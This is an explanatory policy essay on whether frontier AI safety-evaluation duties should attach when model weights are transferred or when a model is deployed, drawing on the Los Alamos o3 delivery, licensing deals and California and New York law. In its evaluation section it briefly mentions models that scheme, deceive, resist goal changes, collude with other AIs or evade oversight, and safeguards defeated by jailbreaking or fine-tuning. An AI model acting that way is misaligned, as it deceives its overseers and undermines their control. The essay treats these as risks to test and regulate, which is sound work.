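# Should AI safety evaluation duties attach to the transfer of a model or to its deployment?

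## What an evaluation duty is and what sets it off

Safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Several governments now require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them or to publish how they manage the risks, and many developers have promised tests in their own rules. Any such rule has to set the event by which the developer must have finished testing. This is fairly easy when the developer launches its own product, but harder when it licenses, sells or delivers the model to someone else to run. People disagree about whether that transfer should itself require the tests or the tests can wait until the recipient puts the model to use.

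In one such delivery, in May 2025, a representative of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arrived under armed guard at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, according to Keating's (2026) Vox report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong. Scientists there first used o3 for many kinds of research. Later that year the laboratory was running Venado on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the subjects the supercomputer would now be used for.

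When the briefcases had arrived but nobody at the laboratory had yet typed a question, who should already have tested o3, and for what? OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, but the laboratory presumably could not tell OpenAI everything it wanted the model for. In its announcement, the laboratory mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on assessing models, but no tests for this delivery.

OpenAI at least had earlier tests to draw on, because it had released o3 to ChatGPT users the month before. The case is harder when a developer delivers a model to a single customer and has never offered it to anyone else. Under a rule of "test before you launch", the developer can argue that it has launched nothing, and the customer can argue that it did not build the model and does not know how to test it.

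The word used for an event doesn't settle whether it is a transfer or a deployment. OpenAI's partnership announcement, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, used "deploy" for putting a model on Venado, which an export lawyer might well have called a "transfer". Several laws also define "deploy" broadly enough to include some hand-overs.

### Model, weights and system

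A model is the trained AI itself. Its weights are the numbers it acquired in training, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

People use a model through a system, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines as the model once someone has built it into an application, with an interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which it runs. The paper adds that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. ChatGPT running o3 was one system, and Venado running o3 was another. A filter that OpenAI runs on its own servers to catch dangerous requests is part of the ChatGPT system, and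 it does not move with the model unless someone transfers it too.

Hurel and colleagues also make the usual distinction between closed models, which people can reach only through an interface the developer controls, and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Los Alamos delivery fits neither description well, because the public could not download o3 but a copy was running on a customer's machine. Much of the difficulty about transfer comes from cases like this, since people tend to write rules with either a hosted chatbot or a public download in mind.

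The location of the computer does not decide the matter either. In December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude, Anthropic's model, inside their own data centres. The customer supplies the floor space and electricity, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and operates the machines. Because AWS still manages the infrastructure, this is closer to hosted access (use of a model that stays on computers controlled by the supplier or its cloud partner) than to what happened at Los Alamos.

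An evaluation duty can attach to the model or to the system, and the choice matters when the two have different owners. The fullest instructions for testing models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models, and other rules cover systems. But developers who follow it are also expected to consider any software and computing power that they can reasonably foresee others adding to the model. A developer that delivers weights to a weapons laboratory can foresee only some of these additions.

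### What a safety evaluation measures

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, or can help a person do, when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned one when GPT-4o was current. Experts would carry out and troubleshoot a harmless protocol of standard laboratory tasks, used as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and the team would measure how much the model's help increased their accuracy and the share of tasks they completed. Götting and colleagues, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), found that leading language models had already surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols.

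Evaluations of behaviour try to find out how often a model that can deceive its users actually does so. The EU code calls such tendencies "propensities", and its examples include making things up, disregarding the law, resisting changes to its goals, and colluding with other AI systems. Apollo Research, one of the outside testing organisations that Hurel and colleagues describe, specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

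In the remaining kind of test, testers attack a model's safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access) to measure how strong they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. The European Commission's code asks developers to test their safeguards this way and names two methods of attack, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its refusals) and fine-tuning (training the refusals away). Anyone who holds the weights can attempt fine-tuning.

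These tests can call for different versions of the same model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the guardrails on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. A tester who sees only refusals may miss a dangerous capability and record a false negative. Evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. But testing that version does not measure how strong the filters are. The statement "the developer tested the model" is therefore incomplete unless we know which version the developer tested and for what. If the recipient is getting only the model's weights, good test results for the filters on the developer's website are nearly irrelevant.

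All of these tests are still rather crude, and choosing the right trigger will not fix them. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of evaluation as not fully mature and warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases.

### The four parts of a duty

Anyone writing an evaluation duty has to answer four questions, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

1. Who owes the duty? It could be the developer, a later holder who passes the model on, or the recipient who runs it.
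2. What must they test? The rule has to pick out the model or the system, the version, the risks and the depth of testing.
3. What event triggers the duty? By that event, somebody must have finished the tests.
4. What follows from a bad result? Possible answers run from nothing at all to a ban.

The EU's rules for the most powerful models cover all four. The duty falls on the "provider" of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that this would apply to some 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. The provider must assess at least four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence,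 and harmful manipulation. Under the code, it must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

The party that owes an evaluation does not have to run it itself. The code makes the provider responsible but tells it to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases. Similarly, a developer could owe an evaluation before a transfer and pay a specialist to run it, or ask the recipient to run part of it on the recipient's own machines. Who runs the evaluation does not settle whether the developer remains answerable for the result.

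The trigger sets a deadline, and testing has to start well before it. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers have had less time in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the duty falls due on the day of the transfer, the developer needs to give testers a finished model about a month earlier. If it falls due when the recipient first uses the model, that month of testing can come after delivery, but a bad result would then come too late to keep the weights from the recipient.

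### Testing, publishing and withholding

A law can impose a duty to test a model, a duty to publish the results or the testing methods, or a duty to withhold the model if the results are bad enough. It can impose any one of these without the others. People often describe a law as "requiring safety testing" when it requires something else.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) says a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles the risks of its frontier models. The developer must also publish what a California Legislature analysis calls a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It must comply with its published framework, and the state's attorney general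 can seek civil penalties if it does not. How much testing the law requires therefore depends on what the developer has promised, and a promise to test before every transfer becomes a legal duty. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

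In the EU, the duty to test comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, and the duty to publish is weaker. Under the European Commission's code, a developer sends its full report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, and publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about a model that its eventual recipients do not.

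Either the developer or a government can withhold a model. Under the EU code, the developer itself must decide not to proceed. The Commission's own enforcement powers, including recalls, were due to begin in August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the United States, Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block is most useful before the developer hands over the weights. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but recalling weights from a customer's computer depends on the customer deleting every copy.

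### The candidate triggers

Five events could set off the duty. In the order in which they usually happen, they are:

1. Training. The duty falls due while the developer is still making the model, for instance when training passes a set amount of computation.
2. Internal use. The developer's own staff start to rely on the model, perhaps to write code or to help build its successor, before any outsider has seen it.
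3. Transfer. A recipient gets the weights, or the power to run or alter the model outside the supplier's control. At Los Alamos this was the delivery of the briefcases.
4. Deployment. Somebody puts the model into use. In the narrow sense, this happened at Los Alamos when the first researcher ran o3 on Venado.
5. Material modification. Somebody changes the model, or what surrounds it, enough to make the earlier results unreliable. The EU code's examples include further training, access to more tools, and more computing power at the time of use.

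Events usually follow this order, but not always. OpenAI deployed o3 to the public before it delivered o3 to Los Alamos, and a recipient may modify a model before using it. A change of use can also matter when the weights stay the same. The code lists a material change in how people use a model among the grounds for revisiting its assessment, and a move from general science to nuclear weapons research could plausibly qualify.

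A rule can also use more than one trigger. Under the code, developers should run light, often automated tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access. They need to do the full assessment only when the model is approaching the market or changes materially. A law could similarly require some tests at transfer and others at deployment.

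The question arises when a developer is about to give a recipient a model's weights, or the power to run or alter the model beyond the developer's control. Must the developer first complete the same safety evaluations it would owe before deploying the model itself, even if the recipient may not use the model for months, or ever? If some of those evaluations can wait until deployment, which ones, and must the developer or the recipient run them?

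## The ways a model can be handed over, and what control passes each time

Companies hand over models through licences, partnerships, installations, private clouds and releases. Whatever the arrangement is called, a definition of transfer has to account for what the recipient can do with the model afterwards.

### What counts as a transfer

A transfer gives a recipient the weights, or the power to run or alter the model outside the supplier's control. "Outside the supplier's control" is hard to apply, because suppliers nearly always keep some influence, such as the ability to refuse updates or go to court. One test is whether the supplier could stop a recipient who refused to give up using the model. There has been a transfer if the supplier could only ask, threaten or sue, but not if it could stop the model by its own act, for instance by cancelling a password or shutting down a server.

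Having "the weights" should mean having a copy that one can read and use. A storage company that keeps an encrypted drive does not have the weights in this sense if the only key is at the developer's office. A recipient might instead get a sealed machine with no network connection. The recipient can't copy or alter the model inside, but this is also a transfer because the recipient can run the model for years outside the supplier's control.

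Control over a model can be separated into five powers: seeing what people use it for, altering it, removing its safeguards, copying it, and withdrawing it. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights has nearly all of them, but some arrangements split them up.

Refusal training transfers with the weights, but a recipient can leave out separate safeguards such as filters and monitoring. A customer can also request a version that refuses less, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

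### Hosted access, resale and managed machines

A supplier of hosted access can cut its customers off. Anthropic's terms for education customers let it end their access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse. A supplier can also let customers in one by one. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with a separate approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Nobody could stagger access to a model whose weights were already on the customers' machines.

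By August, government staff could use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for organisations (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). This was a government deployment without a transfer, whereas at Los Alamos OpenAI delivered the model weights to the government.

Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. This gives the customer some power to alter it, but the supplier can inspect the training data, refuse the job or delete the result. The supplier still controls the altered model, so this isn't a transfer either.

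When a cloud company resells a model, the end customer gets ordinary hosted access, and the cloud company has the weights on its own machines. The cloud company is a recipient of the model if its staff can read the weights and run them for the company's own purposes, even if the contract forbids this. It is only a host if encryption or the developer's own administrators keep the weights out of its reach, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they do.

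On this definition, a fully managed private cloud, where the supplier or its cloud partner runs machines set aside for a single customer, is not a transfer. That holds even for machines in the customer's own building, like those Amazon offers for Claude, as long as the operator keeps the administrator passwords and can switch the model off. It becomes a transfer if the customer can disconnect the machines and keep the model running. A supplier that can't enter the building or reach the network where the model runs has made a transfer, even if it nominally manages the model.

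Customers often buy private clouds for secrecy, and an operator may set up its software so that it cannot read their requests. A supplier in that position still controls the model but can't use monitoring as a safeguard.

### When the weights leave

Once the customer runs the weights on its own machines, the supplier needs the customer's cooperation to monitor or control the model. If the site is air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), the supplier can't monitor the model, repair it or switch it off unless the customer lets the supplier's staff on site.

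Anyone with readable weights can already fine-tune a model, so a licence to modify it mainly makes that lawful. The licence also affects what the supplier can foresee, because a company that has sold permission to retrain its model can hardly claim that it didn't expect the customer to do so.

A sale of all rights gives the buyer ownership of the model and the sole right to run it, but the seller can still run the model unless it deletes its copies.

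Open-weight release transfers a model to everybody at once, and the developer doesn't know who the recipients are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer can't recall published weights and that users can fine-tune away the safeguards at very little cost. It also cites research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

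When a whole company is sold, the weights can stay on the same servers, with the same engineers and filters, while a new owner takes control. This changes who controls the supplier, but the definition doesn't treat it as a transfer until the weights move to the buyer's own systems. But a developer could put a model into an empty subsidiary and sell the subsidiary. The buyer would then get a copy of the weights without the developer's staff and safeguards, and a sensible rule would count this as a transfer.

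Much the same applies to affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership. An affiliate that uses the model on the developer's servers, with the developer's monitoring, has hosted access. An affiliate with its own copy and its own engineers is a recipient, even though the annual accounts may treat it and the developer as one business.

Developers also share models with outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, from white-box access, which extends to the weights, the architecture and the training data. Grey-box access falls in between and gives a limited view of the model's internal workings. An evaluator who inspects the weights on the developer's machines has not received a transfer unless they take away a copy. A rule that required full testing before every transfer would stop developers from giving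 weights to the people meant to do the testing. It would need an exception for evaluators, probably with a time limit, since Hurel and colleagues include "access persistence" among the security risks of outside testing.

Someone who steals a model gains the same practical powers as a buyer. But nobody handed the model over, so the theft is not a transfer and can't trigger a duty to test the model before transfer.

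The following table shows who has each power in practice, whatever the contract permits. It describes the copy of the model that the recipient uses. A supplier that keeps its own copy also keeps its powers over that copy.

| Form | Who can see use | Who can alter it | Who can remove safeguards | Who can copy it | Who can withdraw it | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
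| Resale, partner only hosts | Partner, perhaps supplier | Supplier | Supplier; partner for its own filters | Supplier | Supplier or partner | No |
| Resale, partner can read and run the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner | Yes, to the partner |
| Fully managed private cloud | Operator, unless its software prevents this | Supplier | Supplier or operator | Supplier | Supplier or operator | No |
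| Weights on the customer's own or air-gapped machines | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Yes |
| Weights with a licence to modify | Recipient | Recipient, lawfully | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient | Yes |
| Sale of all rights | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Yes, once the buyer has the weights |
| Open-weight release | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Yes |
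| Sale of the whole company | The company, under its new owner | The same | The same | The same | The same | Not until the weights move |
| Affiliate with its own copy | Affiliate | Affiliate | Affiliate | Affiliate | Affiliate | Yes |
| Evaluator working on the supplier's machines | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
| Evaluator with its own copy | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Yes |
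| Theft | Thief | Thief | Thief | Thief | Thief | No, but the same powers pass |
| Distilled copy (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Not of the original |

In nearly every row, either the supplier keeps almost all the control or the recipient gets almost all of it. This makes a rule easier to draft, but in practice it is hard to find out which row a given deal belongs in.

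### Los Alamos: control without ownership

A supplier can own a model but have no practical control over it. Meta's release of open weights is an extreme case. Its licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that someone allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Meta still legally owned the models but had no way to switch them off.

OpenAI's position at Los Alamos is probably similar, except that it has one known customer instead of many unknown ones. Keating describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't remotely monitor what researchers ask o3 or shut it down. The laboratory also decides who can use it. When the laboratory moved Venado to the classified network, it cut off a number of scientific projects already under way on the machine.

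That one delivery reached several institutions. Under the agreement OpenAI announced, researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories were to share Venado, and OpenAI was to work with Microsoft on the installation. If the duty to test passed to "the recipient", somebody would have to decide whether that meant Los Alamos, all three laboratories or the Department of Energy, which oversees them.

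By the test above, this was a transfer. It would still be one if the contract forbade the laboratory to copy or retrain the model, because OpenAI could not enforce the ban without the laboratory's help. In its August 2025 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory did not say who owns the copy on Venado, who may modify it, whether anyone from OpenAI can review its use, or whether the laboratory must delete it when the partnership ends. A document that the public can't read may answer these questions.

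### Microsoft: rights that may run ahead of control

Rights to a model can also pass before its weights do, or without them. According to The IPKat's *Vow renewal in Silicon Valley* (2026), a post on an intellectual property law blog, Microsoft has had special rights to OpenAI's models since 2020, when it obtained exclusive access to GPT-3, an early language model. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure for use in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot.

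OpenAI and Microsoft gave more detail when they signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. A company with all of these can run or change a model without the developer's help, so if OpenAI delivers weights on these terms, it transfers the model. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032.

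The October terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's "research", which included models intended only for internal deployment or research. These rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most fields), whichever came first. A licensee could therefore have a claim to a model that its developer never meant to launch. If the developer only had to test models before launch, it might hand over such a model untested.

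Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. It did not say then whether the October provisions on weights, fine-tuning code and internal research models still apply. In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, Malik (2026) reported a new revision in July, but OpenAI had already announced its main point, the end of exclusivity, in April.

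None of these announcements lists the models Microsoft has received. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, and has the right to use them in its own products, but outsiders can't tell which models it only hosts and which it also possesses independently. A licence to weights gives Microsoft the right to demand or use them, but it can't run them until it receives a readable copy. The loss of exclusivity affects whom else OpenAI may license, but wouldn't remove any copies Microsoft already has.

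OpenAI seems to have had practical control of its models without complete freedom to exercise that control. Its engineers could presumably have uploaded the files for certain open-weight models before October 2025. But OpenAI listed the ability to release such models among the things that changed that month, which implies that the earlier contract did not allow it.

Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 deal. The shares gave it a financial interest and perhaps some influence, but not the ability to run OpenAI's models, which comes from the licence and from hosting.

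Practical control is a better basis for an evaluation duty than legal title. Testing a model before transfer is useful because of what the recipient will be able to do with it, and legal title has little effect on that. Contracts still matter as evidence, since they often show what the supplier expects to happen after the transfer.

### Apple, Google and distilled copies

In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's Foundation Models, the models behind Siri and other features, would be "based on" Google's Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too demanding for a phone (Google, 2026).

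This could have meant that Google was licensing its weights to Apple, and many people read it that way. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article that collected press reports on the announcement, cited a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract and not a licence. The article put the price at $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The companies had disclosed no financial or technical details.

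Apple gave more detail in June, when its representative, Subramanya, said it had trained four of its new models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In this method, called distillation, a developer sends prompts to an existing model, collects the answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones, without transferring the existing model's weights.

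Distilling a model does not transfer the original. Using Gemini's outputs does not enable Apple to run Gemini. Apple has made a new model and has whatever duties a developer owes for it. But distillation does move something of value. Hurel and colleagues list "capability reconstruction" as a security risk alongside theft of the model itself, and once a customer has trained its own model, the supplier can close the customer's account but can't take back what that model learned.

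When a customer distils a supplier's model by training a new model on its outputs, it seems better to put the testing duty on whoever trains the new model, and to let the supplier set in its contract whether customers may use outputs in this way. Anyone with hosted access can collect outputs, sometimes without the supplier's knowledge, and the supplier can't test a model that somebody else has yet to train. One could argue that a supplier who knowingly helps with distillation has handed over the important part of its model and should owe the same tests as if it had handed over the model itself. This argument has some merit when the copy is nearly as capable as the original.

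The answer is different if the supplier does the distilling. A supplier that trains a small model on a large one's outputs and then delivers the small model's weights has transferred the small model. The supplier shouldn't be able to rely on the large model's test results alone, because the small model may have learned the large model's dangerous abilities without its refusals.

The Apple arrangement may involve more than distillation. Subramanya was talking about models built for Apple's own chips, but Private Cloud Compute also includes Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA processors, according to WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026). Some other model presumably runs on those servers. Public accounts don't make clear whether its weights are Google's, Apple's or a mixture, or who may alter them.

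Google's access to user data is clearer. Google agreed that its technology would operate under Apple's rules and confirmed that it would not get Apple's user data, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*. Google may therefore own the servers, and possibly the model, without knowing what people ask it. If the weights are Google's and Apple has no readable copy, this is hosted access without Google's monitoring. If Apple does have a readable copy, Google has transferred the model, even if that copy has never left Google's data centre.

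## How current laws define the event that sets off the duty

Most laws on powerful AI models do not distinguish between hosted access and transfer. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to somebody else, so selling a chatbot subscription and handing over the model's weights both count as deployment. The simplest defence, that the developer sold the model to one customer and never launched it, therefore fails. It is harder to determine who counts as somebody else, what the developer must do before the transfer, and who is responsible after a buyer takes over.

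### California's definition of "deploy"

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a developer deploys such a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." Making the model available to one third party is enough, even if the developer doesn't charge for it, advertise it or open it to the public, and even if the recipient never runs it. The word "copying" suggests that legislators had more than chatbots in mind, since people who use a model through a website can't copy it.

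A developer that hands over a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not deploy it. The exception has no time limit and does not require the tester to delete its copy afterwards.

A smaller company's transparency report, due by the time of deployment, need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

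SB 53 does not directly require developers to test a model before handing it over, so any duty to test comes from a large developer's own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. A developer would find it hard to write such a framework honestly without planning any tests, but it chooses the tests, the thresholds and the depth. It would seem to comply if it published and followed a framework that required a month of testing before a public launch but only an afternoon before a private sale.

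SB 53 treats internal use separately. The framework must cover the risks of a developer using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so the public receives no documents about a model that is only used internally.

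SB 53 requires the report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Suppose a developer launches a chatbot in March and sells the weights of the same model to a customer in September. The March report may have described filters and monitoring that the customer will not receive, but the developer owes no second report, because SB 53 doesn't treat a change in who controls the model as a modification. The developer's own framework sets out when a modification is substantial, so a careful developer could promise a new assessment whenever it first gives others the weights, though the law doesn't require it to.

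### Four hand-overs under SB 53

In the first example, a developer sells the weights of a new model to a single bank, which will run the model on its own machines to look for fraud. The bank is a third party and can use and copy the model, so the developer has deployed it. The developer must publish its transparency report by the day the bank gets access. SB 53 has no exemption for private sales, so the report must be public even though only one bank will have the model. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

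The hand-over date could be hard to determine because SB 53 does not define "available". If the developer delivers a drive, the sensible date is the day the customer can first read its contents. If the contract instead lets the customer download the weights at any time, the model arguably becomes available when the customer gets the password, even if the customer waits six months to use it. That reading seems right, because by then the developer has nothing left to do and no further chance to withhold the model.

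If the recipient is a co-development partner, such as a cloud company that will help finish training the model, California's exception for development applies and no report is due, even though the partner may have full practical control over its copy. The exception depends on why the developer handed over the model, not on how much control it gave up. This is reasonable while the partner is developing the model, but it is less clear what happens when the partner finishes and starts using the model in its own business. A new permission to use the model would presumably be a deployment. If the original contract covered both stages, the parties would have to argue about which purpose was "primary".

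The exception is also in some tension with the rule. "Modification" by a third party is one of the things that make a hand-over a deployment, yet a partner that fine-tunes the model can plausibly call this development. The exception is probably best read as covering a partner that improves the model for the developer, but not a customer that adapts it for its own product. The text does not settle the point, so a developer could argue that a licence is a collaboration.

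A transfer to an affiliate is the least certain of the four. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. But the statute uses the term to add up a group's revenue, and it does not define "third party". A subsidiary could count as a third party because it is a separate legal person. Sending it the weights would then be a deployment, and a large developer would owe a public report. Or the group could count as one business, as it does when the statute adds up revenue. The subsidiary's work with the model would then be internal use, and a large developer would owe only confidential summaries. Microsoft would probably be a third party to OpenAI on either reading, since a stake of about 27% does not normally amount to control.

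SB 53 does not regulate a public launch by a buyer that has acquired all the rights to a model but has never trained one. The law treats the sale as a deployment by the seller, and its duties fall only on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The buyer therefore does not have to produce a transparency report, a framework or incident reports, however many people use its product.

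Fine-tuning the model might change the buyer's position. The 10^26 threshold includes computing power from the original training run as well as from later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A strict regulator could argue that the buyer now has its own frontier model because the original computing power counts toward the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the buyer has used very little. The second argument seems stronger, and if it is right, a company can buy a very capable model, train away its refusals for a modest sum and sell access to the result without becoming a frontier developer under California law.

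The seller may still have duties, because it must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models within 15 days of discovering them. It is unclear whether a model still counts as "its" model once the seller has sold every right to it. A seller with no access to the buyer's machines will also discover few incidents.

### Lawful federal activity

Deliveries to the US government are a special case because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Such a risk is otherwise, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The California Assembly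 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the federal exclusion among the exemptions that amendments had added to the bill.

The exclusion limits which risks a developer must consider, but it does not exempt the hand-over itself. A company that delivers a new frontier model to a federal agency has still made it available to a third party and still owes a transparency report, but its assessments need not consider what the agency will lawfully do with the model. California does not require the developer to treat the agency's use of the model to help design nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, even though this use is what sets the agency apart from other recipients. The developer would still have to consider a foreseeable risk that a spy steals the weights from the agency, because theft by an outsider is not federal activity.

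Even this rule would be hard to apply to Los Alamos, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. The laboratory's work would probably count as federal activity, but the statute does not mention contractors. OpenAI delivered o3 to the laboratory before SB 53 took effect, so nobody has had to decide the question.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list of terms to review does not include "deploy" or "third party". A new definition of "frontier developer" could still cover companies that buy models, though the instructions to the department suggest keeping the term for companies at the frontier.

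### New York's rights-transfer clause

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered some buyers of frontier models. If a developer transferred the full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the law's duties from then on, even if it had never trained a model.

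The seller still had some duties. The 2025 text defined "deploy" to include making a model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", so the sale was itself a deployment, and the seller had to meet the law's requirements before selling. The seller was responsible up to the sale and the buyer afterwards. These rules set out fairly completely who owes what, at least for a total sale.

Few transfers are total sales, however. The clause would not have applied to a licence, even an exclusive one that included the weights and the right to modify them, because the licensor keeps the underlying rights. It would not have covered Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI. A seller that kept one minor right might have remained the responsible developer of a model it could no longer switch off. The clause would also have let a developer shift responsibility for a dangerous model by selling it to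 a company with no staff and no money, because the 2025 text did not require the buyer to be able to test the model.

That first version required more before deployment than California's law does. A large developer needed a written protocol detailing how it tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing had to cover whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model. Nearly all of these become easier once the recipient has the weights. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk.

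Two of its other definitions would have affected the cases discussed earlier. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the duty by keeping a model in-house. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The law might therefore have covered a company that, like Apple, trains models on another company's outputs, but only if it had also spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

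None of this is in the current law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January as S. 8828, repealed and replaced the whole 2025 article, including the rights-transfer clause. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and no provision passes the duties on to a buyer.

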